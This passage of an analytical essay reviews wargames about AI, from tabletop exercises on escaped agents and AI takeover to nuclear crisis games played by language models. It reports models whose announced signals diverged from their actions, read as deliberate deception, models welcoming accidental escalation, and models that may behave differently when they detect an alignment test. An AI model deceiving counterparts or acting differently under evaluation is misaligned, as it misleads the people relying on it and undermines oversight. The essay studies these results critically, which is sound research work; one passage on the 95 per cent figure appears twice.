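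The outcomes of this exercise appear to be much less well documented than those of Intelligence Rising. *AI 2027* has two endings, one of them disastrous for humanity. It lists wargames among the things that informed it, along with trend extrapolations and expert feedback, but that list doesn't show how often the AI wins or how often a pause holds. Accounts of individual games are slightly more informative. In one variant, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had those qualities, and the AIs won easily. A player in both games attributed the AIs' win to China's weaker bargaining position, since the United States had more computing power and could ignore China's proposals.

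The two games suggest that the organisers can change the ending by changing the character of one government, so it is hard to identify a typical outcome. Two games are far too few to show that a pause depends on Washington.

### What the longer games add and lose

| | RAND's Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of play | Two hours | Four to five hours on average | Three to four hours |
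| Time covered | One week | Two years a turn | One to three months a turn |
| Company players | None | Two of the four teams | Yes |
| What the AI does | Follows the script | Depends on research choices and dice | Depends on a player, whose values come from dice |
| Origin of the crisis | Script | Players' choices and dice | Scripted start, then players' choices |

Players of Robot Insurgency learn that agents have escaped, but can't find out from the game why anyone built such agents or failed to secure them. In the longer games, a debriefing can trace a crisis back through the decisions that led to it. In the game with the broken safety agreement, those decisions include a treaty without an arbiter, a secret build-up and a government's choice to ignore what was happening. Somebody could have acted differently at each of these points. RAND's groups try to recover the same information by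 backcasting, but they have to imagine the earlier years, which players of the longer games have played through.

The company players also have interests of their own. In Intelligence Rising, a developer may have a secret project, a rival six months behind and the government's promise not to ask questions, so officials can't assume, as they can in a crisis game, that it will help once someone explains how serious the situation is. A game without company players could hardly have produced the finding that companies talk about safety while neglecting it.

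The longer games lose detail. A government can take only two policy actions in two years. A company can use one of its two actions to tell the government about the escaped agent, but the game is too coarse to include the lawyer's doubts, the missing telephone number or the six hours that Larkfield spent waiting for an analysis. These games largely leave out incident escalation, though they make conflict escalation easier to see. Anybody writing a playbook for the first day of an emergency would learn more from a crisis game.

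Results from Intelligence Rising are also harder to compare across groups than RAND's. By the fourth turn, each group is playing in a different game world, and the facilitators varied in how they resolved a nationalisation or judged the safety of an advanced system.

### Are the conclusions built into the rules?

Many of the findings of the 43-game study could be traced to the game's rules. Governments fall behind because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act first. The US government struggles to nationalise companies partly because facilitators demand extra checks when it tries, to represent resistance in Congress or the courts. Parties cheat on agreements after a facilitator privately asks each of them whether it would like to. Races with many AI systems end badly because each extra system needs its own safety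 roll. Events move quickly because the technology tree is short.

In their first paper, Avin and colleagues acknowledged that the accelerated timeline was a limitation, noted that experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, and said they stressed this bias in every debriefing. They argued that role-play is best suited to large and uncertain changes, that a dramatic setting holds players' attention, and that nobody can realistically play the politics of 2050 or 2100. They also thought decision-makers needed to prepare if radical changes might come within decades.

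By 2025 they had a better reply. They had set the pace faster than their own median estimates to make players consider that progress might be faster than they expected. To their "chagrin", the faster pace proved more accurate than those estimates. This is a fair answer to anyone who called the timeline absurd in 2020. But they offer no scored comparison of the tree with real events, and a good guess about the speed of progress up to 2024 doesn't show that the rules about danger are right. Nobody had deployed RTAI, so there were no real events to show whether the safety roll was too harsh or too lenient.

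The AI Futures Project's wargames helped shape the *AI 2027* scenario, which now sets their starting point and pace. If a new game ends much as the scenario does, that is only weak evidence for the scenario, because the two share most of their assumptions.

This matters more because the games change people's minds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard Intelligence Rising mainly as a teaching tool and report that it can greatly change players' beliefs, partly by making drastic change from AI feel like a normal subject for discussion. The facilitators also grew more afraid of war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that Western states kept their independence. Some of what they learned came from watching players respond to rules that the facilitators had written.

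Not every finding follows directly from a rule. The game allows teams to hold back RTAI, and facilitators repeatedly offered the choice, so it is informative that no team took it. But the setting may have encouraged players to go on. In the game that ended in nuclear war, one of the American players realised that he ought to prefer a rival's victory to everyone's defeat, but felt he shouldn't act on this in what was supposed to be a fun, competitive game. Afterwards he asked for a version that everybody could win together.

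Designers could test both suspicions fairly easily. They could add the shared victory he wanted and see whether any team waits. They could also leave the pace of progress to chance, as the AI Futures Project does with the AI's values, so that in some games the technology stalls at the second level. If players still steal, cheat and rush in those games, the designers' timeline can't be the main reason.

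## Experiments with human experts, and what a few runs can prove

A designer who suspects that one rule is causing the results can run the game many times with that rule and many times without it. In *experimental wargaming*, researchers plan this comparison from the start. They have many groups play the same short game, randomly vary one feature between groups, and compare the decisions. Because the assignment is random, cautious and aggressive players should be spread roughly evenly across both versions. If the decisions still differ by more than chance would explain, the feature is the likely cause.

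The drawback is a loss of realism, because researchers simplify the game to isolate one variable. Rautenbach thinks this simplification allows dozens or even hundreds more runs than a traditional wargame. He points out that chess allows great creativity within strict rules. But a chess player can't propose a new piece, and some of the most useful contributions in RAND's games were requests for things the designers hadn't supplied.

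Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has shown that many busy, senior people will play such games. Players of a nuclear crisis game she devised in 2018 include former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. The game had been run 115 times by the time Reader Supported News published *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*.

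### The Taiwan Strait experiment

Schneider also worked on *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an experiment about an AI-enabled weapon in a crisis set in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, and China has responded with large military exercises. China's maritime militia is crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and has fired on a helicopter, without hurting anyone. The American commander wants to switch on a new defence system that uses AI to identify threats and can fire with or without human approval.

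The players play deputy cabinet officials who advise the President. His priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. In the first move, each team recommends rules for using force. It can select any of seven options, from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI choose targets and shoot. Three days later, whatever the team recommended, the AI-enabled system opens fire on the militia and causes heavy Chinese casualties. In the second move, the team plans a response, with options from diplomacy to invasion.

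The researchers varied three features at random:

| Feature | One version | Other version | Effect on human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI in tests | 70–85% | 95–99% | None found |
| Crew training | Mostly basic and on computers | Extensive, in high-stress conditions | None found |
| China's reaction to the deaths | Calls for calm and withdraws its vessels | Claims control of the seas and air around Taiwan | Yes |

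The version published in 2024 covers 107 experts in 21 teams, and the latest version covers 214 experts in 48 teams. The experts had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces and government. Lamparth and colleagues saw a tendency for accuracy to affect the first 21 teams, but it was not statistically significant. With 48 teams, they report no effect. Some weak effects seen in a small series of games are likely to disappear in the same way when more teams play.

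The weapon's accuracy made no visible difference, which is surprising because a system that misjudges up to 30 per cent of threats is far more dangerous than one that misjudges at most 5 per cent. Players may have distrusted the weapon in either case, or missed one line in a long briefing. The experiment may also have been too small. If 24 teams received each version and half of all teams chose a given action, the two groups would have to differ by about 28 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large only one time in 20. With 21 teams in total, the gap would have to be about 43 points. Even if RAND had used its first 52 runs on a single scenario and split them at random into two groups, it would have needed a gap of about 27 points.

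The experiment also has no version without the AI weapon, and the weapon misfires for every team, so the experiment can't show whether having such a weapon makes a crisis worse. The one clear result, that players respond differently to a threatening China and a restrained one, would probably hold in a crisis without AI.

Schneider's team has kept running the game. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes an autumn 2025 session in which American staffers and China specialists played China's military leaders. Every group kept a human in charge of the final decision to fire, however dangerous the crisis became, even though the system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests.

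### The same game played by language models

The researchers also gave the Taiwan game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in versions from 2023 and 2024. A single model played a whole team. It received descriptions of six players. For each move, it wrote a conversation of about 1,050 words among them and chose the team's actions. Each of ten invented teams played all eight combinations of the three features, for a total of 80 games per set-up.

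For about half of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no significant difference in how often models and humans chose them. In the latest version, GPT-3.5 matched the humans on 16 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. These matches are weak evidence of similarity, because a real difference can fail to reach significance when the human sample is small.

All three models were more likely than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI choose targets while a human decided whether to shoot. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational, choosing to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4. Adding the President's three priorities to its briefing made it fire more often, perhaps because protecting American lives was listed first.

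Lamparth and colleagues conclude that models can be more aggressive than experts. They measure aggression by subtracting the number of calming actions from the number of aggressive ones, and they acknowledge that the labels are subjective. For example, keeping humans in charge of both targeting and firing counts as aggressive, and so does a military posture meant to preserve the status quo. The individual actions chosen are more informative than the overall score.

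The models were worst at imitating a group. Their simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's actions. These models could not have replaced human players in a study of how the people in the room affect a decision.

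The models' reactions to the random features also changed between versions of the study. In the published version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded to the weapon's accuracy but not to crew training. In the latest version, neither responded to accuracy, and GPT-3.5 responded to training. These results are best treated as unsettled. Newer models may behave differently again. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests three of them in 21 nuclear crises, and in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From* (2026), AI players at first avoided war.

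### Other experiments on AI and military decisions

In early 2023, CSIS tested whether it matters how much players know about a rival's AI. The 29 players described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* each had at least ten years of national security experience and represented the fictional Green State. Their ally was in a dispute with Purple State, and both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons. CSIS randomly gave players either an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities or notice that these were unknown. It had fixed Purple's moves in advance, so the conflict grew worse whatever the players did.

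The two sets of players did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomacy and force, the pressure they applied, the parts of Purple's military network they targeted, or their estimates of nuclear risk in either of the last two rounds. But after Purple struck Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited strikes, while the others favoured a stronger conventional attack. CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's AI make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

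That is plausible, but it was the only significant result in six comparisons. If nothing had any effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. CSIS also states that AI "does not pose risks on its own". Its design can't establish this, because both sets of players faced a rival that had AI. CSIS suggests adding a version in which the rival has none.

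More recent work tests individuals. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. The cadets then usually received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The study looked for *automation bias* (relying too much on a machine) and *algorithm aversion* (rejecting its advice too readily). It compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

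Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets trust machines more appropriately. But the cadets had also identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, which is close to guessing. People who are good at a task have less reason to take advice. Because the experiment randomised the advice but not who attended West Point, the cadets' greater skill could explain why they switched less often.

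The cadets' experiment detected a difference of about four points because each person made ten decisions. A game with 48 teams would almost certainly miss an effect that small, so the two results on accuracy and testing don't necessarily conflict.

An abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports algorithm aversion, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage, and finds that explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. The abstract is probably from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a close replica of an AI system for military targeting. All this work concerns weapons and advice, and none of it randomises what officials know about an escaped agent or how soon a company calls them. The RAND games' main findings therefore still depend on runs without a controlled comparison.

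### What four runs can prove

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a human team with an AI in a Taiwan crisis game. Each played the American National Security Council against Americans playing China. The human team was more confrontational than the AI, the reverse of what one would expect from the aggressive models in the Hoover experiment. China backed down against the humans but attacked two groups of islands when it faced the AI. Each version was apparently played only once, so the difference could be due to the players, the model or luck.

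More runs put tighter limits on the true frequency of a behaviour, *p*, meaning the share of runs in which it would appear if the series went on forever. The chance of seeing the behaviour in all *n* independent runs is *p*ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives a lower limit on *p* of 0.05^(1/*n*). For four runs the limit is 47 per cent, because if *p* were any lower, the behaviour would appear in all four runs less than one time in 20. If the behaviour never appears, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

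| Runs | Example | If seen in every run, true frequency is at least | If never seen, true frequency is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Robot Insurgency | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | Viral Uplift | 74% | 26% |
| 26 | RAND's loss-of-control study | 89% | 11% |
| 43 | Intelligence Rising | 93% | 7% |
| 115 | Schneider's nuclear game | 97% | 3% |

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. By this calculation, that result is compatible with just under half of such groups reacting this way. Mixed results are even less precise. If a behaviour appears in one run out of four, such as noticing that the telephone network might be compromised, the standard two-sided 95 per cent range for its true frequency is 1 to 81 per cent.

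### Why the real uncertainty is greater

These limits assume that the runs are independent and that the players resemble the people who would handle a real crisis. Neither is true of the games so far. Organisers invite people who are interested in AI, and they may react differently from a real cabinet. Suppose 85 per cent of invited groups would call Beijing, but only 30 per cent of real committees would. Four invited groups would all make the call about half the time (0.85⁴ is 52 per cent). Running the game 100 times would give a more precise estimate of the rate for invited groups, but that rate would still be far above the rate for real committees.

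A shared facilitator, expert briefing or list of options can push every group the same way. If there is a 20 per cent chance that something in the script would produce a particular reaction in every group, then the chance of seeing that reaction in every run is at least 20 per cent, however rare it would be without the script. The calculation above can then no longer rule out any frequency, however many times the same script is repeated. Editing the script between runs, as RAND did with Robot Insurgency, doesn't solve this either, because the runs are no longer repeats of a single game in which the reaction's frequency could be estimated.

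Discussion also makes players less independent of each other. The 50 people in Robot Insurgency had four conversations, and one respected former official could have changed the mind of everyone in the room. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent players by dividing the actual number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* measures how alike its members' answers are, from 0 to 1. If the 29 CSIS players talked in four groups of about seven, and *r* was 0.5, they would count as about seven independent people. The Hoover researchers avoid this problem by counting 48 teams rather than 214 experts.

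Analysts also usually decide which behaviours to report after they have read the notes. If each of 40 topics has an even chance of coming up in any run, an average of two or three will come up in all four runs by luck (40 × 0.5⁴ = 2.5). Analysts can avoid mistaking such coincidences for a pattern if they write down the expected reactions before the first run.

Random assignment solves some of these problems. If the facilitator nudges every group towards caution, the nudge affects both versions of the game, and the difference between them may still be sound. But random assignment doesn't make the players more typical, so a feature of the game that influences academics may not influence a president.

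### Games that look for problems

One could argue that this is the wrong test for a small series of games. War on the Rocks distinguishes exploratory games, which examine a new problem, from games that designers repeat to draw inferences. It adds that when a game is run only once or twice, part of its value lies in how players decide as well as what they decide.

It takes far fewer runs to discover an issue than to measure how common it is. If half of all groups would raise a point, four runs have a 94 per cent chance of bringing it up at least once. If one group in five would raise it, the chance is 59 per cent with four runs and 89 per cent with ten. A point can be good even if most groups miss it. An engineer can check the danger to the telephone network without another game, whether one group noticed it or all four did.

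The choice of participants still matters when the aim is to find problems, because people with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things. An organiser would do better to invite a telephone engineer to the fifth run than to repeat the fourth with similar officials.

Many of the published claims stay within this aim. Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised each point without generalising from those counts to governments. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game between NATO defence attachés and an AI-run Russia. The game tested whether an off-the-shelf AI could play a credible adversary, and the paper states that the exercise did not evaluate NATO's decision-making.

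Some claims need more evidence than an exploratory game can provide, such as the finding from Intelligence Rising that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. The table's upper limit of 7 per cent for such delays would apply only if all 43 games had reached that choice and the facilitators had recorded every one. They completed forms for only 17 games, and zero out of 17 would give a limit of 16 per cent. Allowing for like-minded players and shared facilitators would raise it further. Some teams might well wait, so a designer could look for the conditions that would persuade them to.

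Live Science ran the headline *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* and noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) give 95 per cent as both the share of games in which at least one side made nuclear signals and the share with tactical nuclear use.

The paper reports that at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and that both sides did so in 95 per cent of games (20 out of 21). It gives the same figure for games with tactical nuclear use, by which it means that at least one side reached rung 450 or higher.

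Even then, the figure may be slightly too high. Two of the rungs above 450, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities, which a state can make without having fired anything. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those came from three separate games in which nobody went on to use one, the share of games with nuclear use would be 17 out of 21, or 81 per cent.

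## Wargames played by language models

Researchers can run a game many more times if they replace the human players with language models. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimate that models can complete hundreds of runs in hours, while human players need months for dozens. This could ease the shortage of runs that limits most of the games described so far, but every copy of a model has the same biases. Repeated runs with one model therefore measure that model precisely but reveal little about how people or other models would play.

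Some researchers run these games to learn how the models themselves behave, since governments may come to rely on their advice in a crisis. Others use the models as stand-ins for human players, to learn what people would do. The same game can be good evidence of how models behave but poor evidence of what people would do.

### How the games work

The researcher writes a prompt that tells a model which leader it is playing, what has happened and what it is allowed to do. Each turn, the model receives the latest news and replies with a decision. Some games make it choose from a list of actions, while others let it describe any move. Fixed rules, a second model or a human then determine the outcome. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Shall We Play a Game?*, call a game "open-ended" when players describe their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators propose the outcomes. Finally, the researcher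 scores each action for severity, so that a computer can compare hundreds of games.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and five colleagues, including Lamparth and Schneider from the Taiwan experiment, published the best-known early study in 2024. Five models played the leaders of invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the players could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model, the "world model", wrote the consequences. Some games started from a neutral situation, others from an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers' scoring gave a nuclear strike far more weight than a show of force, so one extreme act could dominate a mostly peaceful game's total.

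In Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five models escalated and tended to fall into arms races. Peaceful actions were still more common than aggressive ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. The worst of the five was the only one not trained with human feedback, which uses people's ratings to teach a model to give the kind of answers they prefer. A follow-up in 2025 with 12 newer models gave similar results.

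### A tournament of nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. In each game, the two models led nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army and a leader known for taking risks.

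Each turn, a model first assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it issued a *signal* declaring what it intended to do and chose an *action*, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and each learned the other's signal and action only afterwards.

The models chose their actions from a list of 30, adapted from an "escalation ladder" by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave every rung a number that the models couldn't see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to the original positions 0, all-out conventional war 100 and a limited nuclear strike on a military target 450. The top rung, 1000, was a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Fixed rules decided the outcomes. The side that went higher on the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won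 the game.

The models' signals did not reliably match their actions once a crisis became dangerous. Low on the escalation ladder, Claude did roughly what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but between 200 and 500 on the ladder it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. Payne interprets much of this mismatch as deliberate deception and quotes the models' written reasoning in support.

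The gap between a model's signals and its actions can be measured, but the motive is harder to establish. Each model wrote its reasoning before it chose an action, so the reasoning could have shaped the choice, but it may not have. In some games, GPT-5.2 correctly described how its position was getting worse and then continued with the same restraint.

**Accidents.** Any action from nuclear signalling upwards had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally landing one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. Models could have explained them in public statements, but some instead wrote about benefiting from the mistake, since the opponent might now think them reckless. A state whose AI agents escape would face a similar difficulty, because it would have to convince its rival that it hadn't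 sent them.

Nine games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, after which the side with more territory would win, though half of them ended in a knockout well before that. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn, reasoned that it would otherwise certainly lose, launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six open-ended appearances, counting both sides when it played itself, and in all eight with a deadline.

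That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the deadline may not be the only cause. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while some of the games with deadlines told the players that an enemy was about to attack or overthrow them. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He could do so by running the alliance scenario with and without a 15-turn limit. Whatever the cause, a developer that had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended scenarios would have concluded that it was unusually mild.

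The models also differed in where they stopped:

| Level reached, as a share of each model's 14 appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

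GPT-5.2 never chose the top rung, although the bottom row makes it look like the most dangerous of the three. It chose 725 in one game and 950 in another, and accidents raised both choices to the top rung. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been told that the side that struck first would probably survive. Claude repeatedly threatened to attack cities but never did.

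### What the 95 per cent counts

The tournament became known for the figure of 95 per cent, which commentators have reported in different ways. Live Science ran the headline *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* and noted that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, give the figure twice, once for games in which at least one side made nuclear signals and once for games with tactical nuclear use.

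The paper reports that at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and that both sides did so in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). It separately reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, meaning that at least one side reached rung 450 or higher.

Even then the figure may be slightly too high, because two of the rungs above 450, at 850 and 950, are threats of a strategic strike, which a state can make without having fired anything. Payne appears to count three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games in which nobody went on to use one, the share with actual nuclear use would still be very high, at 17 out of 21, or 81 per cent.

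A count of games also does not show how often the models made this choice. With 329 turns across all the games and two players in each, an average game contains about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 9 per cent chance of being at rung 450 or above, the chance of at least one in a game would be 1 − 0.91³¹, or about 95 per cent. Models that held back ten times out of eleven could therefore produce the same headline figure. The count of games is the right measure for a real nuclear crisis, where a single such choice matters, but it exaggerates how often a model usually behaves this way.

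### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie think these games reveal very little about wars that humans would run. They regard a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, so they call it a "category error" to treat a contest between models as one. They praise Payne's design and have no objection to studying the models, but they reject the conclusion that a real crisis would go the same way.

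They also attribute the results to the published text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and scholars have written much less about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war after the first few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while the doubts they voice in private meetings probably never reach the training data. The public record would then make the world look more warlike to a model than it is.

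This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the three models behaved so differently, since they have presumably all absorbed Kahn and Schelling. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. When Claude played itself in a different scenario, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat. Rivera's result is consistent with this, since the model without such training escalated the most. Panda and Reddie describe Payne's hypothesis as nearly the reverse, that this training makes models escalate.

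League and Dawson suggest that the cause of escalation may lie in the game. In their own version, AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without a nuclear demonstration. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

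The researchers ran each version only a few times and don't name the model. They acknowledge that their results can't decide the matter, because their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the open aims and the free choice of moves. Still, the contrast is useful. In their game, an instruction to win led to war, but extra weapons didn't.

Payne's rules partly support their suspicion. A player gains territory by acting more aggressively than its opponent, and territory decides the winner. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions don't count deaths. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that models may learn to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possibility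 is that, in this game, a player that makes a concession while its opponent advances loses ground at once.

The briefings also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, players read that success required decisive nuclear action. A human who complied would be following instructions, which would reveal little about their attitude to nuclear war. But Claude, given the same scenario, noted significant gaps in the intelligence and opened by returning its forces to their original positions, so the rules and briefing don't fully determine how a model plays. The most likely explanation is that the game rewards escalation and the models differ in how readily they respond, though 21 games are too few to be sure.

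League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate the causes. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, and vary whether the player gets a goal or sets its own, and whether it picks moves from a list or describes them. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 400 runs, half with a set goal and half without, a difference of about 10 percentage points in how often the game goes nuclear would be statistically significant. The Taiwan experiment had 48 human teams, so a difference had to reach 28 points to be significant.

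### Would another test give the same answer?

Rewording the prompt might change the result of such an experiment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. Payne played most combinations of models and scenario only once, so some of the differences between his models could come from variation between runs.

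The language of the prompt may also influence a model's decisions. Payne ran all his games in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same final decision in a scripted crisis and varies only the language of the prompt, to test whether associations in the training text for a language such as Japanese can strengthen restraint. This isolates one cause much better than a tournament does, but a single scripted decision leaves out reputation, which mattered a great deal in Payne's games. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings there because GPT-5.2 had bluffed before.

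Models may also respond differently when they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states this problem in its title; alignment is the match between an AI's aims and those of the people it serves. If a model can detect that a wargame is a safety test, its restraint there is weaker evidence of how it would advise a general.

These studies change the test instead of repeating Payne's tournament with newer models. Payne expected new versions to replace his three models soon and warned that they might behave differently, so his percentages are best read as describing only those three. The more durable finding is about method, since a model that looks restrained in one scenario may not be restrained in the next.

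### A model plays Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame in which fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, escorted by naval ships, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. NATO had to work out whether the move was civilian or military.

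The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the largest for Putin's regime, and had the model weigh their interests each turn before it made a single national decision. It also included a penalty for escalation, which was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The attachés had 30 minutes each turn to reach a majority, and if they didn't, the alliance did nothing. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

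The model was a difficult opponent for the attachés. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged film of the boarding to present it as an act of aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. An opponent like this could help an organiser find out where an alliance disagrees, whether or not Moscow would have acted the same way.

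Four outside experts on Russia thought the model too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, had one leader contact another in private, or lashed out. Some participants felt that it kept up the same pressure whatever NATO did. The prompt may also explain this, since it penalised escalation and adjusted the weights only slightly in response to events. For example, a NATO use of force raised the defence ministry's weight by just 0.1. By contrast, Payne's models, which gained territory by escalating, made nuclear threats in every game. The two games differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but the contrast fits League and Dawson's explanation.

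The model also made mistakes. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one, which the Latvian attaché noticed. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, although Russia doesn't sell Poland any. The gamemaster missed both errors, and less expert players might have accepted them.

The experts' verdict is useful but limited, because no human team played Russia for comparison. The experts might have found a human team unrealistic too, and they knew they were judging a machine. A fairer test would show them moves by a model and moves by human specialists without revealing which were which. Bias is another reason for caution. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research in which models tested on UN Security Council records generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. A model with that bias might play Russia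 as Western writers describe it.

### Preparing games and predicting people

The case for using models is stronger when they help prepare and analyze wargames than when they play them. Panda and Reddie have doubts about AI players, but they want models to draft scenarios and injects, predict what information players will request, look for contradictions in scripts and sort through hundreds of pages of notes after the game. People check the results in each case, and a mistake means some extra editing.

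*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, an open-source system in which AI, humans or a mixture can handle any stage of a text-based game, from scenario writing to analysis. Its demonstrations include a simulated run of HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes unclassified games in which intelligence officers play with help from language models. Unlike a game between two models, these games can show how officers use an AI adviser.

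Simulating an incident exercise with language models is an inexpensive way to rehearse it. The organisers of the Larkfield game could have models play both teams 50 times before inviting anyone. If the government team never asked developers about overnight activity, the inject might be too vague. If every run ended the same way, one of the options might be too obvious. The organisers could revise the script at once in response. But if the simulated company waited for the full analysis in 40 of the 50 runs, they couldn't conclude that 80% of real companies would do the same.

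Using a model as an adjudicator is riskier than using it as a player. A player's false claim can be challenged, as the Latvian attaché showed, but an adjudicator's false claim becomes a fact of the game. If a model rules that isolating a data centre stops a rogue agent, every later decision depends on that ruling. If a model adjudicates, organisers should at least have an expert approve each ruling, or run the same game under several adjudicators to see whether the outcome changes.

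Language-model wargames have the least support as a way to predict what people will do. In the Taiwan experiment, models and human experts differed on about half of the possible actions, and the team members the models simulated hardly ever disagreed. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that leaders in a crisis often need to slow down, see the other side's view and understand the harm a war would do beyond material damage. A model's speed and lack of emotion may therefore be weaknesses, and running more games can't correct for them or for the differences found in the Taiwan experiment.

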